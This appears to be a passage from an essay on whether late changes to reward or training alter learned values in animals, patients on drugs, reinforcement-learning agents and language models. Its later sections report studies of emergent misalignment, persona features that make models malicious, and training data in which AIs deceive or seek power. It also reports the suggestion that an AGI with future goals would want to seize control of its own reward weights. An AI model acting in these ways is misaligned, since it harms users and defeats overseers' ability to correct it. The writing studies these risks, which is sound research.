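Pregnancy can begin well after puberty, and researchers can interfere with its hormones in mice. In *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023) repeatedly placed pups with ten female mice before, during and after pregnancy. The females took an average of 478 seconds to carry a pup back to the nest as virgins, but 40 seconds late in pregnancy, when they also spent more time crouching over pups. Females whose ovaries the researchers had removed did not change in this way, despite similar contact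 with pups. Mice that first met pups late in pregnancy were also highly parental, so the change did not depend on practice.

Most of the changes were still present a month after birth, when the hormones were back to their usual levels. Ammari and colleagues traced the effect to a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, which is part of Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. Oestradiol made these neurons quieter at rest but more excitable, and both effects later wore off. Progesterone made them grow more dendritic spines and receive more excitatory connections, and these changes persisted. In mice that lacked the receptor for either hormone in these neurons, pregnancy did not increase parental care, and giving birth did not make up for the loss.

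This is closer to a rewritten rule than salt appetite is, because pregnancy altered the circuit itself and the alteration outlasted the hormones. But it doesn't show that learned values also changed, because a mouse with a permanently stronger inborn response to pups would keep retrieving them whatever she had learned before. The change may also have conflicted little with the females' earlier values, since virgin female laboratory mice often look after pups anyway, whereas most wild virgin females kill them.

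In a sharper reversal, virgin male mice often attack pups but retrieve them after mating and living with a female, according to *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior*. This change follows a new experience, so it is not a clean case of late reward change. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (2026) likewise reports that experience alone can produce high levels of parental care. Late experience and late reward change can apparently lead to the same behaviour.

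The same review describes widespread changes in grey matter in mothers' brains that correlate with hormone levels and with how mothers respond to their infants. In people, however, hormones act alongside social expectations and months of preparation. Many parents endorse their new priorities so fully that they would refuse a drug to reverse them. Others love their children but resent no longer wanting so much of their old life, and some feel little attachment at first.

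### Dopamine agonists

Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine, which the brain needs to control movement. Drugs called dopamine agonists treat the symptoms by stimulating dopamine receptors. The drugs also stimulate receptors in pathways involved in reward (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026, *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease*). Some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, which doctors call impulse control disorders.

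In *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020) screened 470 patients in Luxembourg for these disorders with one item from a standard rating scale. The screen was positive for 15.4% of the 253 patients who took agonists and 6.9% of the 217 who did not. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* reports that the risk rose with the dose in a Spanish cohort of 613 patients. Neither study assigned the drug at random, so the patients who took it may have differed in other ways, but the link with dose makes it more likely that the drug itself contributes. Some people are also more vulnerable than others, since patients with these disorders were more likely to have had similar problems before or to have an impulsive personality.

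*The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, provides some evidence on what happens when patients stop taking agonists. About 45% of all respondents reported at least one impulsive behaviour, from binge eating (23.2%) to pathological gambling (4.2%). Most of these behaviours were more common in people taking agonists than in people who had stopped. Doctors often withdraw the drug because a patient has developed such problems, so the group that had stopped probably included many people who once had them. Their lower rate is therefore fairly good evidence that the urges often fade. But the survey did not follow the same people before and after they stopped, so it can't show how many kept a learned taste for gambling.

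Urges that fade when the drug stops are evidence against a lasting change in learned values, but not evidence for lock-in. If wanting changes when the drug starts and changes back when it stops, it depends on current conditions. Stopping the drug is like restoring the old reward code, which programmers would not do after a successful edit.

Rates of gambling don't show whether patients endorse it. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) lists legal, criminal and family problems among the consequences, and most patients are probably not glad of them. A patient who resents the urge to gamble may give his wife his bank cards and ask for a lower dose. His wanting has changed, but the change conflicts with his remaining values, and he is acting on those values.

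An agonist is also a crude edit. It alters signals that many rewards share, rather than adding a rule that casinos are good. What a patient then pursues presumably depends partly on what already appealed to him and what is available.

### GLP-1 drugs and alcohol

GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity, and some patients noticed that they had lost interest in alcohol too. If the drugs make alcohol less rewarding, their effect is comparable to an edit that weakens a value an AGI already has.

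Randomised trials have had encouraging but mixed results. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* (2026) describes a trial in which 127 people who wanted treatment for their drinking received weekly injections of either a placebo or exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, for 26 weeks. Only 58 completed it. Exenatide did not improve the main drinking outcome overall, but it weakened the brain's response to alcohol cues and may have helped participants with obesity.

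Semaglutide has done somewhat better. Participants in the trial described in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* lost about 5% of their weight, and none had a serious adverse event. A 2026 review, *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface*, reports that they also drank less in a laboratory test, had fewer drinks on the days they drank and felt less craving. By September 2026, according to *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, semaglutide trials had also found fewer heavy-drinking days, though the effects varied between outcomes.

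Observational data suggest the same effect. *Associations of semaglutide with incidence and recurrence of alcohol use disorder* compared the health records of 83,825 patients with obesity. Over a year, those taking semaglutide had a 50–56% lower risk of alcohol use disorder than those taking other weight-loss drugs. Doctors chose which drug each patient received, so the groups may have differed from the start.

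It isn't yet clear that these are late reward changes. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* lists weight loss and aversion caused by the treatment as alternatives to a direct effect on reward. If semaglutide makes someone feel sick after two glasses of wine, she may learn to avoid wine because it now precedes nausea. Her inborn reward rule would be the same, since nausea was always unpleasant, and only her experience would have changed. Her new dislike might then outlast the drug, whereas a direct reduction in reward might end with it. Trials that tracked people's craving after treatment could help distinguish the two. People who stop semaglutide generally regain much of the weight they lost, which suggests that at least the drug's effect on appetite for food is temporary.

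The people in the exenatide trial had sought treatment, so they presumably already thought that they should drink less. A drug that reduced their craving would bring their desires closer to that judgement without having to change it. Dopamine agonists can do the opposite, by making someone who disapproves of gambling want to gamble. In both cases, the drug can change what people want while leaving their reflective judgement much the same.

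### Edits that nobody prepared the learner for

A defender of P4 could object that evolution prepared animals to accept the natural changes. Wild animals often run short of sodium, so we would expect rats to have a circuit that responds to the shortage. Ammari and colleagues' experiment supports the objection, because pregnancy had no effect on parental care when the relevant neurons lacked one of two receptors. The neurons had to be able to respond to the hormones before the hormones arrived. An AGI whose programmers rewrote its code unexpectedly might have no comparable preparation.

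The medicines are evidence against part of this objection. Humans did not evolve to cope with dopamine agonists, yet these drugs seem to change what some adults with Parkinson's want, long after childhood. But even if agonists caused the whole difference that Binck and colleagues found, the drugs would have produced a positive screen in only about one extra patient in 12. The medicines also work through evolved receptors and strengthen or weaken rewards that people already had. None of them makes people want something that has never rewarded any human being.

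The thirsty rats may be a better guide to such an edit. They had no inborn link between thirst and a lever for sugar water, so the lever did not become more attractive until they had drunk sugar water while thirsty. If a learner has no ready-made response to an edit, the edit would probably take effect more slowly, through experience under the new rule. That requires some plasticity and the right experience, but no special preparation by evolution.

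These cases count against a strong form of P4, which says that changing an adult's reward is as futile as showing a new mother to a bird whose window has closed. They don't refute a weaker form, because none of these experiments changed the reward for a value after researchers had shown that its window was closed. A direct test would be to weaken the drive to follow in a goose that had imprinted on a boot, and then check whether it still wanted to be near the boot. Geese naturally stop following their mothers as they grow up, but this is hard to interpret because their parents also drive them away.

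Programmers could also prepare an AGI for later changes to its reward by training it early on several reward rules, each with its own signal, so that it learns to want different things when the signal changes. Dickinson and Balleine's pretrained rats adjusted at once because they had already tried sugar water while thirsty. Similarly, an AGI might adjust immediately to a later switch to one of those rules, but it would still have to learn a rule unlike any of them.

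## How a late reward edit reaches learned values

How long an AGI takes to learn an unfamiliar reward rule depends mainly on how it stores its values, how large its learning steps are and which experiences it learns from.

### One value and one learning rate

The simplest rule for learning a value from reward is

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the agent's estimate of what an act is worth, r is the reward it receives after performing the act, and the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V. So after each try, the agent moves its estimate by a fraction α of the gap between the reward it got and the reward it expected.

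Suppose packing away the jigsaw has always earned the tidy robot 10, and V has settled at 10. The programmers then edit the code so that the same act earns −5. If α is 0.1, the first try under the new rule lowers V by a tenth of 15, to 8.5. The second lowers it by a tenth of 13.5, to 7.15. After n tries,

V = −5 + 15(1 − α)ⁿ

This falls below zero once (1 − α)ⁿ is less than 1/3.

| α | Tries until V is negative | Time at one try per evening |
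|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | One evening |
| 0.1 | 11 | 11 evenings |
| 0.001 | 1,099 | Three years |
| 0 | Never | Never |

The same edit can therefore look instant, slow or impossible, depending on α. After a month at α = 0.001, V would still be about 9.6, and an observer would have trouble telling this robot from one that had stopped learning.

The robot's behaviour can change before V turns negative. Suppose shelving books is worth 6 to the robot. At α = 0.1, three tries at packing the jigsaw lower V to 5.9, so the robot switches to the books. Because it has stopped packing, V stays at 5.9 even though packing now earns −5. Once the books are all on the shelf and the next best chore is worth only 3, the robot will go back to packing the jigsaw.

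A learning rate of zero is common in practice. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that developers prevent most deep-learning models from adapting after deployment.

Programmers could also set V directly instead of editing the reward. Byrnes describes one such plan in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, in which programmers find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the AGI, set its value very high, and then limit further updates so that the desire can't fade. This would work at any learning rate, but the programmers would have to find the right concept among millions of unlabelled ones. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since he proposed it in 2023.

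### Stored values and planned values

The formula changes the value of one act, but most plans have several steps. Before the robot can pack the jigsaw it has to fetch the box, which earns nothing by itself. A common method, *temporal-difference learning*, trains the value of each step on the value of the next one:

V(fetch) ← V(fetch) + α(V(pack) − V(fetch))

If both values start at 10, α is 0.1, and the robot goes through the whole routine every evening, the value of packing turns negative after 11 evenings. The value of fetching the box takes 23, because each update moves it toward the value of packing, which is still falling. Earlier steps would take even longer.

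An agent that plans does not need to wait for this. It has a model of what each act leads to and a *reward model*, which predicts the reward for each outcome. To evaluate fetching the box, it predicts what would follow and adds up the predicted rewards. If the predicted reward for packing changes from 10 to −5, every plan that ends with a packed jigsaw loses value the next time the robot considers it, including plans it has never tried.

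Animals seem able to do something similar. In experiments that Edward Tolman reviewed, rats explored a maze with no food in it and appeared to learn little. Once the experimenters added food, the rats quickly did almost as well as rats that had found food there from the start. They had evidently already learned the layout, and they used it as soon as it led to something they wanted.

The reward model still has to learn about the edit. If it learns from experience, it follows the same formula, and at α = 0.001 it would be just as slow to predict a negative reward for packing. The advantage of planning is that a single corrected prediction changes every plan that depends on it. Programmers could avoid this delay by letting the planner use the reward code directly. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) mentions one family of planning agents, PETS, that works this way.

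Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to evaluate plans with its Thought Assessors, not by consulting its reward code. Learning about an edit to that code would update its world-model but would not by itself change the Thought Assessors. Similarly, people become addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it.

A brain-like AGI would probably combine values computed by planning with stored values, because planning everything to the end takes too much computation. With ten options at each step, looking 20 steps ahead means comparing 10²⁰ sequences. A practical agent looks a few steps ahead and uses a stored estimate for the rest. MuZero, a program that set records on Atari games, combines search and a learned value function in roughly this way. Many neuroscientists likewise think that people have both a deliberative system, which considers possible futures, and a habitual one, which reinforces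 actions that led to reward.

In a mixed agent, a reward edit could affect some choices before others. The robot might soon work out that packing the jigsaw tonight is a bad idea, yet still favour a plan to have the living room bare by the weekend, because its search doesn't reach the end of that plan, which still has its old stored value.

### Changing one reward after training

Van Seijen and colleagues designed a test called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) to check whether agents revalue distant plans when a reward changes. The agent first learns its way around an environment with two goals, T1 and T2. Reaching T1 earns 4 and reaching T2 earns 2, so from most places the best choice is to head for T1. The experimenters then cut the reward at T1 to 1 and leave the reward at T2 unchanged.

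For a while after the change, the agent trains only in a small area around T1 that it cannot leave. It can learn that T1 now earns 1, but it sees nothing of the rest of the environment. Then the experimenters put it between the two goals. An agent that plans with an accurate model should head for T2 immediately, but one that relies on stored values will still head for T1, because its training near T1 did not change the values it stored for the area between the goals.

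The simplest version was a grid of 25 by 4 squares. For each agent, van Seijen and colleagues calculated a "regret", roughly how much more training it needed before it reliably went to T2.

| Agent | Regret, in thousands of training steps |
|---|---|
| Planner that recalculates every value | 0 |
| The same planner with a learning rate ten times smaller | 0 |
| Planner that updates only the value of its current square | 1.7 |
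| Sarsa(λ), which stores values and has no model | 14.9 |
| Sarsa(λ) with a learning rate ten times smaller | 134.8 |
| Q-learning, which also stores values and has no model | 39.5 |

Reducing the learning rate made Sarsa(λ) about nine times slower to adapt, roughly as expected from the formula. The lower rate made no difference to the full planner, which had corrected its reward model near T1 before the test began.

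MuZero did not do as well as a full planner. But on a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill, its regret with the best settings was 2.2 thousand steps, lower than the 7.3 thousand for Sarsa(λ). PlaNet, another agent with a learned world-model, could not master the original task, so the test could not show how it adapts.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) turned LoCA into a pass-or-fail test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. An agent passes if it learns to act almost optimally throughout the environment while training only near T1. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which both learn a world-model from images, on a simulated arm with two targets. Both agents mastered the original rewards but failed to adapt to the new one.

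Wan and colleagues then let the agents train throughout the environment again, still under the new reward. This resembles an ordinary late reward edit, since the agents could now experience everything the new reward affected. The agents that had kept their old training records still performed poorly.

### Why the agents failed

Wan and colleagues identified four causes of failure. One is that the agent updates values only for the situation it is in, so a discovery near T1 doesn't change its values elsewhere. They think this partly explains MuZero's result. An otherwise similar planner that updated the values of randomly chosen squares passed the test.

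Another cause is a model that predicts several steps ahead. Such a model learns what usually happens after an act, which depends on what the agent usually does next. If the agent has always gone on to T1, its model will keep predicting T1 from places the agent hasn't visited since the change. A one-step model doesn't depend on the agent's habits in this way. In van Seijen and colleagues' grid, agents with two-step and five-step models had regrets of 24.9 and 34.8 thousand steps, compared with 1.7 thousand for an agent with a one-step model.

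A partial update can be worse than none. In one of Wan and colleagues' experiments, the two planners that failed to adapt mostly moved back and forth between the goals and earned nothing. Sarsa(λ) did better because it kept going to T1 for the reduced reward of 1. A late edit that reached only some of an AGI's values might similarly leave it bad at both its old task and its new one.

The remaining two causes come from replay. DreamerV2 trains on examples from a large store of past records. After the reward changes, most of the records around T1 still contain the old reward, so training on them moves the reward model's predictions back towards it. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues found in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) that DreamerV2 ended up predicting a reward of about 2.5 at T1, halfway between 4 and 1, as one would expect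 from training on equal numbers of old and new records.

A higher learning rate would not solve this problem, because the agent would only settle sooner on the average of its old and new records.

Deleting the old records to fix this exposes the fourth cause, catastrophic forgetting. When Wan and colleagues cleared DreamerV2's store at the time of the change, it learned the new reward at T1 correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else. A small store had the same effect, because new records from around T1 soon replaced all the others.

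### Repairing the replay store

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues solved this by deleting records selectively. Whenever the agent stores a new experience, their method finds old records from similar situations and, if there are enough, removes the oldest. The records from around T1 are soon up to date, and those from the rest of the environment remain. With this change, PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed the test, and DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. On the hill-climbing task, a simpler agent passed with about 30,000 records stored this way but failed with an ordinary store of 4.5 million.

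These environments were easy to explore, and in the arm task the agents needed only about 25 actions to reach a goal. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks might require better planning as well as a better store.

In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) gave the reward model a separate output for each region of the environment. When the reward at T1 changed, the agent deleted its old records of that region, retrained the output for T1 and froze the rest of its model. It adapted much faster than agents with selective deletion and used about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent. It also passed the test when the rewards were noisy and when the ground around T1 became slippery.

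This is a small working example of keeping an agent's knowledge while changing what it values. However, the method divides the environment into regions by reward, which is easy with only two goals, and it is less clear how to do this for everything an AGI might care about.

The agents in these experiments also had to discover the change themselves. Programmers would know about their own edit and could rescore the stored records under the new rule if the records were detailed enough.

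Replay can also produce what looks very like a critical period. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023) let an agent with a built-in reward for curiosity explore an empty arena, then added a ball after 500,000 steps. The agent took ten times as long to touch the ball as an agent that had it from the start. Animals, by contrast, investigate an object sooner if it appears once they are familiar with the place.

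This happened because the agent trained equally on all its records, most of which showed an empty arena. When Kauvar and colleagues made it train more on records that were new or that it predicted badly, its performance on this test improved more than sixfold. They changed the environment, not the reward, but the result shows that a large difference between early and late experience need not be caused by a fall in plasticity.

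### Agents that expect new rewards

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not made it routine for agents to adapt to changed rewards. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) describes standard Q-learning as struggling when the reward function changes, and proposes that agents detect the change and respond to it.

Agents adapt much faster if their designers have prepared them. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a world model on many simulated environments that differed in their physics, the agent's body or the reward. Alongside it, they trained a second network to make small adjustments to the model using a little new experience. In a new environment from the same family, the adjusted model needed only a few seconds of data to outperform ordinary retraining. An edit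 outside that family would be a harder test.

Some agents learn about the world before they have a task. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes Plan2Explore, which explores without any task reward and can then learn tasks with little or no further experience. The paper also cites a proof by Jin and colleagues that, in environments small enough to list every state and action, an agent can collect enough experience without reward to work out a nearly optimal policy for any reward function specified later. So a reward rule introduced after most of the learning can still take effect. But a late edit has to replace values that already guide what the agent does, and these agents had no old task to give up.

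*Successor features* handle replacement better. Instead of storing the value of an act as one number, the agent stores how much of each relevant feature it expects to follow, such as bare surfaces or complaints from the family. The reward rule gives each feature a weight, and the value is

V = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + …

where ψ₁ is the expected amount of the first feature and w₁ is its weight. When the weights change, the agent can recalculate the value of everything it has learned to do, without trying any of it again.

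This works only for rewards that the agent's features can express. Meinert and colleagues add that researchers have mostly tested such methods by training the agent first and then giving it a new reward, without changing how the environment works. They list ten abilities that a continually learning agent should have, including remembering old skills while still learning new ones, and know of no published test in which one agent had all ten.

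### Reweighting several Thought Assessors

Byrnes proposes something similar for a brain-like AGI, in which several Thought Assessors would each predict a different part of the reward. Human-written code would combine their predictions, perhaps as a weighted average. He thinks programmers could then change the AGI's deepest desires in real time by changing the weights. By contrast, he notes that a change to the reward function alters behaviour only gradually in Atari-playing agents that have no world-model.

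Nausea has a comparable effect on people. When someone feels very sick, eating cake becomes repulsive, and even planning to eat it becomes mildly unpleasant. This happens even if they have never eaten cake while sick. Salt-deprived rats showed a similarly sudden change in appetite.

Suppose the tidy robot has always had one predictor for tidiness and another for moving things nobody asked it to move. At first the programmers give the second predictor a weight of 0. On Tuesday they raise it to 1.

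| Plan | Predicted tidiness | Predicted penalty for unrequested moves | Value before Tuesday | Value after Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack the jigsaw | 10 | −15 | 10 | −5 |
| Fetch the box | 10 | −15 | 10 | −5 |
| Wipe the table | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The value of packing the jigsaw falls immediately from 10 to −5, whatever the learning rate, and so does the value of fetching the box. Both predictors stay the same. If the programmers later set the weight back to 0, the value of packing will return to 10.

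The design requires the programmers to have included a signal for unrequested moves from the beginning, and to have let a predictor learn from it while the signal had no effect on the robot's choices. If they add the signal only after the family complains, the new predictor will start out useless and have to learn from experience like any other. The predictor also needs relevant experience. A robot that has packed jigsaws for a year will predict the penalty for that quite well, but it may predict the penalty poorly for something it has rarely done.

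The predictions can also depend on old habits, as they did in the models that looked several steps ahead. The robot values fetching the box at −5 because fetching has always led to packing. If the daughter now wants the box so that she can put the jigsaw away herself, fetching it would do no harm, but the robot will undervalue it until it has more experience. Successor features have the same limitation, since they help the agent revalue behaviour it already knows but not discover new behaviour.

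Byrnes says the idea works for any *actor-critic* agent, in which one part proposes actions and another evaluates them, as long as the reward and the value function both have several components. The part that proposes actions could delay the change, because it learned its habits under the old weights and might keep proposing the jigsaw for some time. An agent that checks each proposal against the new total would reject it, but an agent that acts on habit might not.

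Byrnes compares the weights to a car's steering wheel, which has to turn the wheels immediately for the car to be safe. He adds that a driver can see the road, but it may be very hard to know what an AGI is trying to do at a given moment. He admits that he has no good plan for using the feature to make an AGI safe. An AGI with goals for the future would probably want to control the weights itself, and no choice of learning rate would prevent that.

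### Which of these failures resemble a closed window

The failures in the LoCA experiments are mostly engineering faults, and researchers have repaired each of them in at least one small agent. The repairs are to update values in places the agent hasn't recently visited, use a model that predicts one step at a time, and keep the agent's stored records current and varied. Nobody has shown that these repairs would be enough for an AGI. An AGI would have many more situations to revalue, and its programmers might struggle to tell which old records the edit had made obsolete.

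Stale records can make an agent seem to be past a critical period, because it goes on expecting the old reward however often it receives the new one. Wan and colleagues ruled out that explanation for DreamerV2 by clearing its store of old records, after which the same agent learned the new reward at T1. It had even become too easy to change, since it lost what it knew about the rest of the environment.

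A learning rate at or near zero is the real equivalent of a closed critical period. Wan and colleagues mention agents whose designers reduce the learning rate or the amount of exploration over time because they assume the environment will never change. Wan and colleagues consider this potentially easy to fix. Loss of plasticity after long training is harder to fix, because raising the learning rate may not restore plasticity.

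If a reward edit seemed to have failed, programmers could look for the cause by training a copy of the agent only on experience from after the edit. If the copy's values moved towards the new reward, the likely cause would be the records from before the edit. If they didn't, the programmers could raise the learning rate and try again, and suspect the network itself only if that failed too.

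## What late training changes in language models

Language models are the only capable systems in which researchers can compare early and late training of values, though they are not brain-like AGIs in the sense used here. They learn by the same gradual adjustments as the networks in earlier experiments, and their objective also changes late, when pretraining on text gives way to *post-training*. Post-training uses far less data and turns the model into an assistant, by training it to imitate good answers or by rewarding answers that a grader prefers. Alignment training is the part of post-training meant to make the model honest and harmless.

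A language model lacks two features of a brain-like AGI. It has no separate value function that scores its plans, so researchers have to infer its values from its answers. It also doesn't normally keep learning from reward after its release.

### Reversion after alignment training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are elastic, meaning that a little further training returns them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a model as a compressed copy of all its training data. When new training disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

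|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

Here |D| is the amount of data in a training set, and Δ is how far the model's answers move away from that data. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment training, the model's answers would move 10,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data.

Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B (models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters) on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but their safety declined faster and ended up lower. The initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The decline then levelled off.

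In another test, they saved versions of a model at different points in fine-tuning and trained each version to imitate another. Imitating an earlier version gave a lower error than imitating a later one in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). This is weak evidence about values, since some versions' answers may be easier to predict.

Training on the unsafe answers is also a poor test of reversion, because it teaches unsafe behaviour directly. A fairer test is further training unrelated to safety. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and found no reversion. But this material resembled what the models had already trained on, which may have helped keep them stable.

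Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that training 3-billion-parameter models on 60,000 examples from a chemistry dataset raised the success rate of harmful requests from about 2% to 20–60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that the examples furthest from what the aligned model would say cause most of the reversion to unsafe behavior. If so, developers could reduce it by choosing their training data carefully.

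Even if Ji and colleagues' theory is right, it does not describe a critical period, because it predicts that the larger dataset prevails regardless of which came first. Pretraining has an advantage because its dataset is enormous, and programmers could overcome that advantage with enough late data.

### Values in the pretraining text

To separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity, researchers must add the same kind of material at different stages of training. Tice and colleagues did this with invented documents, such as news articles and stories, about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. In some documents the AI behaved well, and in others it deceived people or sought power. The documents made up about 1% of the training text. The models then answered questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action.

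Before post-training, a model without added documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Documents about well-behaved AIs reduced this to 9%, and documents about misbehaving ones raised it to 51%. All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Without added documents, the rate of misaligned choices was now 34.9%. For the other models it depended on when the documents had appeared:

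| Added documents | Throughout pretraining | Only in the last 9% | Only in the last 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved AIs | 13.2% | 24.2% | 15.2% |
| Misbehaving AIs | 26.9% | 44.6% | 45.7% |

Good examples in the last 1% worked almost as well as good examples throughout, even though the late versions used only about a tenth as many added tokens. The results for bad examples are harder to reconcile with lock-in. After post-training, the model that saw bad examples from the beginning was less misaligned than the one that never saw them, while models that saw them late were more misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They trained only one model per condition, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

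Minder and colleagues found a much larger advantage for early training. Three of them also helped propose raising models like children, and the experiment tests part of that proposal. The team inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written list of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. They gave one model the reflections throughout pretraining and another the same reflections only at the end, then trained both on the same 300,000 conversations.

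The test used dilemmas unlike anything in the training. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can still get the drug. The model with early reflections chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with late reflections. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other model favoured learning and creativity. In smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth as much training text, the gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points.

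These results are the best evidence from language models that values learned early go deeper. They are hard to reconcile with Tice and colleagues' results, but the learning rate may explain part of the difference. Minder and colleagues added the late reflections during the "cooldown", when developers normally lower the learning rate. Tice and colleagues raised the rate again before adding their late documents. If the lower rate caused the early advantage, that advantage came from a setting that programmers control. The kind of text may matter too, since many of Tice and colleagues' documents described situations from the test questions.

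The effect of the early values also depended on post-training. Minder and colleagues' model showed its full advantage on the dilemmas only when the post-training answers were written in the same voice as the reflections. With ordinary answers to the same prompts, most of the advantage disappeared. Once established, however, the values were more robust than the model's refusals. When the researchers disabled the internal signal that makes a model refuse harmful requests, every model became easy to misuse, but those with early reflections still did best on the dilemmas.

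Neither experiment tested whether late training could replace an early value with its opposite. The closest case is the model that Tice and colleagues trained early on documents about misbehaving AIs. Post-training improved its behavior.

### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

Late training can change a model quickly and far more broadly than its developers intend. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to a wider set of 48. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. It largely disappeared when the training requests said that the insecure code was for a security course. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports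 that an open model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 6.6% of the time after the same procedure.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, obtained the same effect with bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. In an experiment close to a late reward edit, they also further trained o3-mini, a finished reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to give wrong answers in most of the subjects tested and became more misaligned on unrelated questions. The new reward therefore changed the model's answers, and possibly its values, well beyond the subject the grader had scored.

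The change was easy to reverse. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, retraining it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and retraining it on a similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the model retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the broad misalignment, while training on the original subject undoes more of what the model learned.

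*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that the effect was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. They propose that models learn many *personas* in pretraining, each a character with consistent traits, and that training on bad advice makes a malicious one more active. They found an internal feature that responded to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

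Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report similar control over four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million pretraining documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, identified a pattern of this kind in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. The model had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show that the pattern came from pretraining.

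If the persona explanation is right, late training selected the misaligned values from what the model had learned earlier. Good values from pretraining did not prevent misalignment when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four of their main models on bad advice. The model pretrained on stories of well-behaved AIs became misaligned like the others.

### The lock-in phase hypothesis

Amaral and Aschheim (2025), in *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, predict that this openness to change will end. By analogy with adolescence, they expect that as models become more capable, they will go from imitating anyone to having a settled identity, with goals and preferences that are hard to change.

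Their experiment fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to act as a "Cautious Scientist". At intervals they tested how often each model refused requests under a set of prompts meant to sway it. They summarised the results as

RE = 1 − 2 × (average distance of each prompt's refusal rate from the mean rate)

RE stands for "refusal elasticity", although a higher score means that the prompts make less difference. A model scores 1 if it refuses everything or if it refuses nothing. The measure therefore shows how consistent a model's refusals are, but does not by itself show what the model values.

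RE rose quickly in some models, but the rise is weak evidence of consolidation. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it rose from 47% to 64% within 20 training steps, then drifted back towards 47% by step 75. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 17% to over 80%, while an internal measure of the scientist persona barely changed. Amaral and Aschheim note that this model also began adding many more disclaimers, which may explain part of the increase. The largest model had only five checkpoints.

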